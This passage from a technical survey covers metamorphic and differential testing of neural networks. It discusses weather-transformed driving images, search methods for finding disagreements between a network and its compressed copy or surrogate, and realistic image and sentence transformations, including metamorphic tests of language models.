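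A claim of "thousands of erroneous behaviors" therefore means little without the tolerance used to count them, and a surrogate that predicts steering angles will need a tolerance rule as well. Results at several tolerances are more informative because they separate small deviations from large ones. At λ = 10, at least 2,465 of the 2,801 fog failures must be Rambo's, since the other two networks had only 336 between them at the stricter λ = 5. Rambo's failures on these images persist at any reasonable λ, though the images themselves could be at fault.

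### DeepRoad and generated weather

Zhang and colleagues made this objection when they introduced DeepRoad in 2018. They thought DeepTest's fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, whereas the density of real fog varies with distance. Its rain was just lines drawn over the picture, but real rain also wets the camera or windscreen and blurs the view. When a network fails on such an image, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault. Filters also cannot produce a convincing snowy road, which needs new textures for the road surface and the trees.

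DeepRoad generates its weather with UNIT, a method partly based on generative adversarial networks. In such networks, one network makes images, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. UNIT's encoder first compresses a sunny road scene into a short list of numbers that represents its content. A generator trained on snowy scenes then turns the list into a snowy picture. Training penalises the system if a scene translated from sunny to snowy and back differs from the original, so it doesn't require photographs of the same road in both kinds of weather. For the bad-weather images, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube videos.

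The relation needs no human labels because it compares the network's outputs on the original and transformed pictures. The outputs are inconsistent if |f(x) − f(T(x))| exceeds a fixed number of degrees, so a network that is wrong by the same amount on both pictures passes. The table shows the inconsistencies for three Udacity networks at four error bounds.

| Weather | Network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
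|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had ranked above Rwightman in the competition, so the ranking on ordinary images did not predict which network would be most consistent in bad weather. The comparison also depends on the tolerance. In rain, Chauffeur and Rwightman look about equally consistent at a tolerance of 10 degrees, but at 40 degrees Chauffeur has 71 inconsistencies and Rwightman has none.

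Autumn's results in rain are strange, because every inconsistent output changed by more than 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it does not use earlier images. Another possible cause is that Autumn's input is an estimate of the motion between frames. DeepRoad translates each frame separately, which could introduce small flickers that look like movement.

The correct steering angle may change even when the pictures are more realistic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may leave out a tree or a car, and that they had no good way to measure realism, so they printed examples for readers to judge. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, excluded snowy conversions from their tests because a slippery road may call for a different steering angle. Some of DeepRoad's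 "inconsistencies" in snow might therefore be sensible driving, although swings of 30 or 40 degrees probably are not.

DeepRoad also checks whether an incoming image resembles the training data and could warn the driver if it doesn't. At one threshold it rejected all the real rainy images and 85% of the real snowy ones, but also 21% of the sunny ones. A weather test needs a much broader definition of validity than this, since it is meant to represent real rain.

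### Driving tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests often require the driving to change with the conditions. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn German and Californian traffic rules into metamorphic relations. For instance, the car should slow down if the program adds a red light at an intersection or replaces clear weather with a dust storm. Image and video generators produce the altered scene as a short clip. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) likewise requires a car to slow down when day becomes night.

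Such relations are closer to real driving, but people do not always agree with them. Liang and colleagues tested six networks, including Epoch, and showed 118 pairs of clips to 15 licensed drivers. The drivers' judgements matched the program's in 66.2% of cases. In another 14.8%, the program reported a violation where the drivers saw none. In one of these, a network kept its speed after snow appeared, and the drivers thought conditions were safe enough. Scene generation is also unreliable, with fewer than half of the altered clips passing the automatic validity checks.

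Some recent papers still use the older kind of relation. *TigAug* (2025) tests whether a traffic-light detector gives consistent results in any weather. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) adds snow while keeping the lane's direction fixed, and it sets explicit tolerances.

A bigger change is closed-loop simulation, in which the network's steering determines what its camera sees next. DeepTest and DeepRoad use recorded images, so a steering error doesn't affect the images that follow, and the tester has to decide how large an error to allow. In a closed loop, the tester can count collisions and lane departures instead. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced a simulator that generates camera and lidar data (laser distance measurements) and responds to the car's actions. Engineers can change the weather or time of day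 with a text prompt.

Baresi and colleagues had already put generated scenery into a driving simulator, using a check to discard images in which the shape of the road had changed. In 108 simulations, they recorded 600 failures by four lane-keeping networks, including Chauffeur and Epoch, which was 20 times as many as the simulator's built-in conditions had exposed. The editing method that exposed the most failures also made the images that people rated least realistic, and the researchers think this lack of realism may have misled the networks.

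## Searching for disagreement between a network and a copy made from it

The driving networks in these tests came from different teams. A surrogate is made from the network it stands in for, so the two usually agree on ordinary inputs and differences are harder to find. Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly with compressed networks, smaller copies that run on phones and other devices too weak for the original. Engineers compress a network by pruning it (deleting weights or neurons that contribute little), quantizing it (storing its numbers with fewer bits) or distilling it (training a small network to imitate its outputs). Compressed networks are no easier to interpret than the originals, but the methods for testing them need few changes to work on interpretable surrogates.

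### Why test data and adversarial examples reveal so little

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, took three networks with 8-bit quantized copies and counted the images that network and copy put in different classes. (The lead author is not the Tian who led the work on DeepTest.)

| Network | Images | Disagreements in training data | Disagreements in test data |
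|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | Handwritten digits | 83 of 60,000 (0.14%) | 9 of 10,000 (0.09%) |
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | 23 of 60,000 (0.04%) | 5 of 10,000 (0.05%) |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 75 of 50,000 (0.15%) | 62 of 10,000 (0.62%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts. The paper gives 0.05% for LeNet-1's test images and 0.38% for LeNet-5's training images, which must be mistakes.

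Tian and colleagues reason that developers would notice a larger number of disagreements because accuracy would drop. Accuracy might not drop, however. ResNet-20 and its copy disagree on 62 test images, yet both classify 91.20% correctly.

Some copies are much further from their originals. In the same study, the distilled copies of two networks for small photographs were 11 and 15 percentage points less accurate than the originals, so each pair must disagree on at least that share of the test images. *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (Rai, Pal and Awekar, 2024) compares the language network BERT-large with five smaller relatives on question answering. The networks often failed on different questions. Of the questions that at least one network in a pair got wrong, both got 22% to 53% wrong, depending on the pair. However, not all five are copies of BERT-large,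 and separate training may account for part of the difference. Ordinary test data is enough to show differences this large, but a search becomes necessary when the copy is close to the original.

Adversarial examples reveal few disagreements. Tian and colleagues used two standard attacks to generate adversarial examples for three compressed digit networks. On average, only 18.6 of 10,000 (0.19%) caused the network and its copy to disagree, which is two to four times the rate for ordinary test digits in the table. This is probably because an image that fools a network usually fools a close copy in the same way. A search for disagreements therefore has to target the difference between the models.

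### TensorFuzz and DiffChaser

In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) trained a digit-classification network with 32-bit numbers and then cut all its numbers to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz keeps a pool of images and repeatedly picks one, adds random noise and runs the network on the result. If the network's internal outputs are far enough from its outputs for every image already in the pool, the new image joins the pool.

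This search found disagreements near 70% of the images the researchers tried. Random search made the same number of changes and found no new disagreements. Each pixel's value could change by up to 0.4, which is a lot of noise if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they often do. Odena and Goodfellow argue that nearly all images within this limit still have a clear class.

*DiffChaser* (2019) searches near a classifier's decision boundary, which separates the inputs it puts in one class from those it puts in another. Two similar networks have nearly the same boundary, so the inputs on which they disagree lie in a thin strip between the two boundaries. DiffChaser therefore looks for images for which a network's top class and some other class have almost equal scores. It makes 1,000 noisy versions of the seed image and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects images with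 small score gaps, combines pixels from pairs of them and changes some pixels at random.

Uncertainty is only an indirect sign of disagreement, because the copy may be uncertain about the same image and still choose the same class. Running so many images in every round also takes a lot of computation.

### How DFLARE searches

Tian and colleagues' program, DFLARE, works on one image at a time and scores it by how differently the two networks respond. It uses only the networks' outputs because the software that runs compressed networks often gives access to nothing else, and because a network with whole-number weights has no gradient to follow.

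1. Start with a seed image that both networks put in the same class, and choose an operator (a type of change) at random. The operators set random pixels to arbitrary values, add one of two kinds of noise, or apply one of three kinds of blur.
2. Apply the operator to the best image so far, which at the start is the seed.
3. Run both networks on the result. If they give different classes, save the image and stop.
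4. Otherwise, calculate the new image's score. If it is at least as high as the best so far, the new image becomes the best.
5. Choose the next operator, favouring those that have often raised the score, and go back to step 2. Give up after 180 seconds.

The score is

H(x) = |p_f(x) − p_g(x)| / δ + O(x)

where p_f(x) and p_g(x) are the probabilities that the network and the copy assign to their top class, and δ is 0.001. The novelty term O(x) is 1 if the two networks' lists of class probabilities, taken together, are unlike any pair recorded earlier in the search, and 0 otherwise.

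Suppose the best image so far has a probability gap of 0.0200 and no novelty point, so it scores 20. A new image has a gap of 0.0195, which is worth 19.5 points. If its outputs are also new, it scores 20.5 and becomes the best image even though its gap is smaller. The novelty point can make up for a gap that is smaller by up to 0.001.

To choose an operator, DFLARE ranks all of them by the share of their past uses that raised the score. It draws a candidate at random and accepts it with probability

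(1 − 1/m)^(k_new − k_old)

where m is the number of operators, k_new is the candidate's rank and k_old is the rank of the operator just used, with the most successful operator ranked first. With six operators, the program accepts a candidate three places below the last one with probability (5/6)³, or about 58%. It always accepts a candidate that ranks higher. After a rejection, it draws again.

Tian and colleagues removed each of these parts in turn. Choosing operators purely at random added only 5% on average to the number of queries, where a query is one image run through both networks. Removing the novelty term increased the number of queries 55-fold on average and lowered the success rate from 100% to 83%. For two of the quantized digit networks, the success rate fell to about 40%.

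They conclude that exploring new outputs is important, but another explanation also fits. A network and its quantized copy give almost identical probabilities, so many changes may shift the gap by less than 0.001. Without the novelty point, the search rejects every change that reduces the gap, so it can easily get stuck. A simple rule that accepted small reductions in the gap might work as well, but the experiment did not include one.

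### DFLARE's results and what they depend on

The researchers ran DFLARE on 21 pairs of networks and copies, with 500 seeds per pair and five repetitions. DFLARE found a disagreement for every seed, using 25 queries and half a second on average. DiffChaser needed about 3,640 queries and 52 seconds, and it often failed on the three large networks for photographs. The table shows five of the pairs, including the ones where DFLARE needed the most and the fewest queries.

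| Network | Copy | Accuracy of network and copy | DFLARE queries | DiffChaser queries | DiffChaser success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 8-bit quantized | 98.81%, 98.81% | 117.0 | 6,041 | 99.7% |
| LeNet-5, digits | Pruned | 99.13%, 98.99% | 22.0 | 6,276 | 98.6% |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | Quantized | 89.42%, 88.89% | 10.2 | 1,511 | 74.1% |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | Distilled | 89.42%, 74.60% | 3.9 | 2,097 | 99.9% |
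| ResNeXt-101, photographs | Quantized | 96.45%, 96.33% | 34.5 | 2,030 | 12.0% |

DFLARE is the more efficient search, but disagreements were easy to find in some of these pairs. The distilled ResNet-20 disagrees with its original on at least 15% of ordinary test images, so it is not surprising that four altered images were enough to find a disagreement.

The success rate also depends on the time limit. In a later experiment that used every test image as a seed, DFLARE succeeded for 10.9% of seeds within 5 seconds on one quantized network, PlainNet-20, and for 76.9% within 15 seconds. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the same pair took 0.47 seconds on average. With that average, fewer than one seed in ten could have taken longer than 5 seconds. Conditions must have differed between the experiments, which is a good reason to set limits in queries instead of seconds.

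A more serious limitation for testing surrogates is that DFLARE can turn scattered pixels black or white and add noise repeatedly, with no cap on the total distance from the seed. Tian and colleagues say the random pixel changes imitate dirt on a lens, but dirt darkens patches of a picture, as in DeepXplore's rule, and doesn't brighten single pixels. With this much freedom, a search can probably find a disagreement near any image for any two networks that are not identical. The 100% success rate therefore does not carry over to a search that may only rotate the picture or change the lighting.

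Their speech recognition experiment used changes that were closer to realistic. The operators stretched each recording in time, shifted its pitch or timing, or changed its volume. With two pairs of original and quantized networks, DFLARE found a disagreement for all 500 recordings, using six to eight queries on average. A single differing word, such as "summed" for "assumed", counted as a disagreement, so there were many chances to find one in a long sentence.

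### When a search finds nothing

DeepXplore tested how similar two networks must be before its search fails. The experiment compared the digit network LeNet-1, trained on 60,000 images for ten rounds, with variants that had slightly different training data, training time or size. For each variant, it measured how many steps the gradient search needed to find the first disagreement with the original, averaged over 100 seeds. The search gave up after 1,000 steps. In the table below, a filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture.

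| Difference between the networks | Steps to first disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | Timed out |
| 1 training image | Timed out |
| 100 training images | 616.1 |
| 1,000 training images | 503.7 |
| 10,000 training images | 256.9 |
| 5 training rounds | 453.8 |
| 40 training rounds | 210.0 |
| 1 filter per layer | 69.6 |
| 4 filters per layer | 18.7 |

The more the networks differed, the faster the search succeeded. It timed out for identical networks and also for networks whose training data differed by one image, though the second pair may still disagree on some inputs. A failed search can thus mean that two models match closely or that the search is too weak to find where they differ. The search was too weak in the case of TensorFuzz's 16-bit network, where random search found no disagreements but a better search did.

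Tian and colleagues used the number of queries DFLARE needed to find a disagreement as a measure of how similar two networks are. They first altered between 10% and 50% of the weights in three networks, raising or lowering each altered weight by 10%. The more weights they altered, the fewer queries DFLARE needed, and the correlation was about −0.97 for each network. They then made thirteen copies of a larger network, VGG-16, and pruned a different layer in each. Although the copies' accuracies all lay between 86.24% and 86.37%, close to the original's 86.34%, DFLARE needed far more queries for copies pruned in the last layers than for those pruned in the first.

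Such numbers are comparable only if the search, the seeds and the permitted changes stay the same. A tester can also apply the idea behind the altered networks to check a failed search, by introducing a known difference into a copy of the surrogate and seeing whether the same search finds it within the same budget.

### Searching over the transformation

DFLARE, DiffChaser and TensorFuzz all change pixels. To test a surrogate under realistic changes, the tester can fix the type of transformation and search only over its strength:

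maximise d( f(T(x; θ)), g(T(x; θ)) ) over θ in Θ.

Here d is a distance between outputs, and Θ is the range of strengths the tester considers realistic. If T rotates a digit and shifts it horizontally and vertically, θ has three numbers, whereas a digit image has 784 pixels. Every candidate is then a rotated and shifted digit, so its validity depends on the choice of T and Θ, not on the search.

*DiverGet* (Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2022) searched this way for disagreements between networks and their quantized copies. Its inputs were hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow bands of wavelengths, and its transformations imitated distortions that occur naturally in such images. It used genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of candidate settings towards the best settings found so far. On average, DiverGet's success rate was about four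 times DiffChaser's. Part of that advantage may come from the distortions it allows, since DiffChaser keeps every pixel close to its original value.

DiverGet saves the transformation settings along with the picture for each disagreement, so a tester can see which transformations cause the most disagreements. Haj Yahmed and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of all tests that produced a disagreement. The success rate is only the share of seeds that led to at least one disagreement, so it can reach 100% for good and bad copies alike.

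Saving θ also lets the search start from the unmodified seed each time, so turning a digit by 5 degrees and then by another 5 means turning the seed once by 10. DFLARE instead applies each change on top of the previous ones, a practice that led to badly distorted pictures in DeepTest.

Another way to keep a search among plausible images is to vary the inputs of an image generator. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) does this with a genetic algorithm to find images on which two classifiers disagree.

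The distance d should vary gradually, because a search learns little from a function that is 0 until the models disagree and 1 afterwards. Many surrogates, such as a decision tree, output only a class. The network's probabilities can still provide a gradual measure. If x′ is the transformed input and c is the tree's class for it, the tester can maximise

m(θ) = max_{k≠c} f_k(x′) − f_c(x′)

where f_k(x′) is the probability that the network assigns to class k. This value is positive exactly when the network prefers another class to the tree's. If the tree outputs 7 while the network gives 0.60 to 7 and 0.30 to 1, m is −0.30. At a larger angle, the tree still outputs 7 but the network gives 0.45 to 7 and 0.50 to 1. Now m is +0.05, and the rotated digit is a disagreement input.

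### Grid, random, gradient and black-box search

The choice of search method depends on how many parameters θ has and on what the tester can calculate from the surrogate.

| Method | Procedure | Needs gradients? | Use with a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Try evenly spaced values of every parameter | No | Works unchanged |
| Random | Try randomly chosen values | No | Works unchanged |
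| Gradient | Move θ in the direction that raises d fastest | Yes | Follows only the network's changes |
| Black-box | Use earlier outputs to decide which values to try next | No | Works, but may lose its guarantees |

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested whether gradients, which work well for changing pixels, also work well for choosing rotations and shifts. It allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width and height. It compared 200 gradient steps with a grid search, the worst of ten random transformations, and a single random one. The grid had 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each search, so a lower number means a better search.

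| Search | Digits | Small photographs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On photographs, 200 gradient steps did about as well as a single random transformation. To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's error against angle and shift for a few images. The plots had many low peaks, and a search that only goes uphill stops at the nearest one. The plots for digits had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fooled a network often formed several separate intervals. A search over three parameters has few directions to try when it meets such obstacles, whereas a search over thousands of pixels can usually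 find a way around them.

A finer grid probably would not have found much more for these transformations. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compared the same grid of 775 with one of 7,500, and accuracy fell only slightly further on the larger grid.

These experiments looked for errors by one network, but a close surrogate may disagree with its network over a much narrower range. Suppose f and g disagree only on rotations between 12.5 and 13.5 degrees. Engstrom and colleagues' grid tests every second degree, so it skips from 12 to 14 and misses the disagreement. A grid with one-degree steps from −30 to 30 degrees takes 61 runs and is certain to find it. The interval covers one sixtieth of the range, so testing ten random angles finds it with probability 1 − (59/60)¹⁰, or about 15%, and testing a hundred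 finds it with probability 81%.

The number of combinations in a grid grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, two parameters give 100 combinations and five give 100,000. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) uses grids only to test finished networks, because grids require too many runs to be used in training. Small surrogates and digit networks run fast enough for fairly large grids. For a large network with several transformations applied at once, random or black-box search is more practical.

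Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, compared gradient, random and black-box search on a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. They rotated the picture, changed its contrast, and counted an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. Gradient search did no better than random search with rotation alone, and did worse than random search with both changes. The black-box method GeoRobust found the most failures. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, it pushed the median error past 1,000 metres within two seconds, while gradient search levelled off at about 500 metres.

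GeoRobust uses an algorithm called DIRECT, which divides the range of θ into boxes and tests the centre of each. It then subdivides the boxes that could still contain the maximum, which tend to be large or have high values at the centre. In the tests with rotation, this narrowed the search to less than 20% of the range within ten rounds.

DIRECT is proven to approach the true maximum, but the proof assumes that the function has no jumps and a limit on how steeply it can rise. A decision tree violates this assumption because its output jumps when the input crosses one of its thresholds. So does any surrogate that replaces values with the nearest of a limited set, as one of Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers does. A tester can still run DIRECT on such a surrogate, but the boxes DIRECT sets aside may contain a disagreement. Theau and Ducoffe faced a similar difficulty. Their proof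 excludes cases where the system switches to a different detected object, and they set the error to 5,000 metres when the system lost the runway.

When the copy is a decision tree, gradient search cannot steer towards thresholds where the tree changes its class and the network does not. A tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the gradient of m(θ) depends only on the network. The search can still find places where the network changes its class and the tree does not.

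One remedy is to search with a smooth approximation of the tree. Theau and Ducoffe used a smooth approximation to replace the part of their system that calculates the position. On the detector's real, noisy output, the original and the replacement had similar median errors, 5.9% and 6.8% of the distance, but a few extreme cases raised the replacement's average error to 58.6%. Any disagreement found with an approximation has to be confirmed on the surrogate itself.

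For a tree and up to three transformation parameters, a tester can sensibly run a coarse grid, then a finer one around the settings where m(θ) was highest, and spend part of the budget on random settings elsewhere. With more parameters, a genetic algorithm or a search like DFLARE's can replace the grid, using small changes to θ as its operators. Running random search with the same number of queries, as Odena and Goodfellow did, shows whether the more elaborate method is worth using. Grids and gradients over θ do not apply to rewording a sentence, because it has no numerical strength to vary. A tester can instead run both models on every rewording in a list or use a search that combines several small edits.

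## Choosing transformations that keep images and text realistic

Fidelity tests allow a wider choice of transformations than robustness tests, because the changed input only has to be valid and the tester does not need to know its correct answer. The tester can use negations, changed names, and the large rotations that DeepTest filtered out.

### Inputs whose correct answer may change

Unlike a robustness test, a fidelity test can use valid images whose correct label has changed, which can greatly increase the number of usable inputs. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, ran five programs that generate test images, including DeepXplore, and paid 220 people online to classify the results. One program, Sinvad, alters the short list of numbers from which an image generator builds a picture. When Sinvad started from photographs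 of house numbers, people judged 90% of its images valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. A fidelity test could therefore use 90% of these images, compared with about 8% for a robustness test.

The other 82% would make a robustness test unreliable if the test gave each image its seed's label. For example, one image began as a 5, but people read the altered version as a 1. If the network also outputs 1, the test counts a correct answer as a failure.

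Some useful image transformations remove the object being classified. In *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) erased the main object from photographs and checked whether the network's prediction changed. They also moved objects to new backgrounds, where the prediction should stay the same. They concluded that more than 5.3% of the correct classifications by ten networks relied on something other than the object. If a network still outputs "keyboard" for a desk with no keyboard on it, a faithful surrogate should too. But the edited photograph is realistic only if the erasing leaves no trace, and most of the study's erasing operations painted over the object in a single colour.

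Changes that preserve the answer are still useful because, when the tester knows the right answer, each disagreement also shows whether the surrogate hides a mistake by the network, as it did with the tilted 7. A disagreement on a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is also a failure of fidelity, but it matters less because neither output is clearly wrong.

The surrogate's purpose also limits which transformations are suitable. If researchers claim only that a circuit completes one kind of sentence, turning the sentence into a question tests behavior outside that claim.

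### Setting the range of an image change

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) chose their transformations using a checklist of computer vision hazards, which covers problems with the light, the air, the object and the camera. They began with 50 transformations from two public collections. Of these, 45 matched a hazard on the checklist, and 31 of those could vary smoothly in strength. They kept one transformation per hazard, which left eight. The checklist is a better starting point than the list of transformations in an image-editing library, because each change chosen this way has a real-world cause.

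The most direct way to set the range is to measure the conditions in which people will use the network. Suppose a digit classifier reads scanned forms. The tester measures the tilt of 1,000 real scans and finds that 99% lie within 8 degrees of upright, so Θ runs from −8 to 8 degrees. This range applies to the image's total tilt after the transformation. If a seed is already tilted by 6 degrees, rotating it another 8 degrees in the same direction tilts it by 14 degrees, which almost never occurs in real scans.

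Conditions also differ between places. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that detects faults in power equipment. The company wanted to test its software for Canada but had photographs from South Korea, so it added rain, fog and snow to them, each at three intensities.

Where such measurements are missing, the tester can find out how strong a change people tolerate. A limit on θ alone is too crude for this because, as Hu and colleagues point out, brightening makes objects easier to see in a dark picture and harder to see in a bright one. They therefore measured the visible change in each picture:

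Δ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing measure of how much of the original picture's information survives. Its value is 1 when the quality is unchanged. Hu and colleagues set Δ to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. A frosted photograph with a VIF of 0.16 has a Δ of 0.84.

About 2,000 people took part in their experiment. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". For each transformation, the researchers sorted 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures by Δ and looked for two thresholds. At the first, people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. At the second, their answers became significantly less consistent with the answers people gave for the originals. Finding the second threshold requires no correct labels. The table shows the four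 transformations they tested on both large and small photographs.

| Change | Accuracy threshold, large | Consistency threshold, large | Accuracy threshold, small | Consistency threshold, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

People tolerated much more frost and compression in large photographs than in small ones, so a threshold from one set of pictures may not suit another. The thresholds for contrast are hard to explain, because in large photographs people's answers became inconsistent at 0.28, long before their accuracy fell, while in small ones accuracy fell first. The thresholds also depend on the size of the experiment, because more participants would make smaller drops statistically significant.

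The right limits also depend on the task. A person can recognise a car in a picture too blurred to show its make, so these limits would be too loose for a network that identifies car models. VIF was designed for changes such as blur, noise and contrast, and is unsuitable for rotation, which moves the pixels but leaves the object clear. For rotation, a tester can show people pictures at different angles and set the limit in degrees.

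### Combining changes at graded strengths

Real pictures often differ from the seeds in several ways at once. A camera may be tilted, out of focus and pointed at a dim scene. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, present a program for testing such combinations. The user chooses the changes and divides each into levels, usually from 0 (no change) to 5. With three changes there are 6³ = 216 combinations:

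- 1 with no change
- 15 with one change
- 75 with two changes
- 125 with all three

TestifAI tests the network under the first 91 combinations and uses the results to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. The forest learns how the changes interact and predicts how often the network would be correct under each of the other 125 combinations. If the changes acted independently, multiplying the accuracies for the separate changes would be enough. For example, a network that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs under three separate changes would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three.

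Arif and colleagues tested this on four image tasks and one language task. The forest was not trained on any combination in which all three changes were at level 3 or above. For those combinations, its prediction of average accuracy was off by at most about 11 percentage points on any task. Skipping the three-way tests cut the number of runs by 58%.

To adapt the method to fidelity, the tester measures the share of inputs on which f and g agree instead of the share of correct outputs. Suppose they agree on 95% of rotated digits and 90% of blurred ones. If the two effects were independent, f and g would agree on 85.5% of digits that are both rotated and blurred. If they actually agree on 70%, the combination causes disagreements that separate tests would miss.

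A predicted agreement rate does not give the tester actual inputs on which the models disagree. The forest also cannot learn about problems that appear only when three changes are combined, because it is trained on at most two at a time. Small surrogates run quickly, so it is usually better to run all 216 combinations. For a large network, a tester can run the single changes and pairs, then as many three-way combinations as possible, starting with those that have the lowest predicted agreement.

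The order of the changes can matter too. Testing every order separately would raise the number of tests from 216 to 916. Most of these orders are unnecessary, since a tester can apply the changes in the order they occur in the world. Fog comes between the object and the camera, blur arises in the lens, and compression happens when the camera saves the file.

The levels also need checking. For driving scenes, Arif and colleagues took their ranges from DeepTest, so level 5 of scaling is the implausible sixfold enlargement. For sentences, the level is the number of edits, but five typing errors would ruin a short question and might go unnoticed in a long paragraph. Errors per hundred words would be a better scale.

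### Six ways to change a sentence

Text has no equivalent of a rotation angle, and changing a single word can reverse its meaning. The table shows six common changes to an invented sentence, "On Friday, Maria watched the film and loved it." The task is to classify the sentence's sentiment as positive or negative.

| Change | Result | Correct sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Maria saw the film on Friday and thought it was wonderful. | Positive |
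| Synonym | On Friday, Maria watched the film and adored it. | Positive, perhaps more strongly |
| Name | On Friday, Ahmed watched the film and loved it. | Positive |
| Typing error | On Friday, Maria watched the film and lovrd it. | Positive |
| Reordering | Maria watched the film on Friday and loved it. | Positive |
| Negation | On Friday, Maria watched the film and did not love it. | Probably negative |

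Whether a change preserves the answer depends on the task. If the question is "Who loved the film?", replacing "Maria" with "Ahmed" in the text changes the answer, but replacing a word with a synonym does not.

CheckList, a method Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 for testing language models, includes two kinds of test that use such edits. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output the same, such as swapping Maria for Ahmed in the sentiment task. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a certain direction. For example, adding "The ending was dreadful" should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

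Both kinds require the tester to say in advance what should happen, which can be difficult. "Did not love it" could describe a film that Maria hated or one that she quite liked. A fidelity test doesn't require the tester to decide which. If the network still outputs "positive" because it has learned to react to "love" and ignore "not", the surrogate should do the same. A negated sentence is a good test of whether the surrogate reproduces that weakness.

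An edited sentence must still be one that a person might write. Automatic negation can easily break this rule. For example, it turns "Although it was slow, Maria loved the film" into "Although it was slow, Maria did not love the film", which is grammatical but makes no sense with "although". Replacing a name can leave it mismatched with a later "she". Testers can avoid most such errors by writing templates with slots for names and verbs, but the sentences will be less varied.

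### What metamorphic tests of language models found

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations for text from 44 earlier papers. They tested 36 of them on three older language models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2). The tasks were answering questions about a passage, classifying sentiment, naming the relation between two people or things, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

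Their program used ordinary code to make simple changes, such as typing errors, and Hermes 2 to make harder ones, such as paraphrases, because a language model usually produces grammatical text. It then ran the model being tested on the original and changed text and compared the outputs. Across about 561,000 tests, the outputs violated the expected relation 18% of the time. The violation rates below are for the changes closest to the six above.

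| Change | Expected output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Synonym | Same | 19% |
| Another word from the same category | Same | 37% |
| Keyboard error | Same | 21% |
| Sentences in a different order | Same | 14% |
| Added negation | Different | 27% |

Even trivial edits had an effect. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a paper about the program itself, describes a question that a passage about glaciers did not answer. GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown", but gave a wrong answer taken from the passage after the program added some spaces to the input.

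However, many reported violations were false alarms. The researchers examined more than 900 of them and judged 62% to be real faults. The false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Because the researchers sampled each combination of model, task and relation equally, the 62% may not hold for all the violations.

Only some of the causes of these false alarms also affect fidelity tests. The most common cause was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. In one case, the program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile and still required the same answer. A fidelity test doesn't require the answer to stay the same, so it avoids this kind of false alarm as long as the edited text is valid. "Apitpul" may not be valid, since few people would type it.

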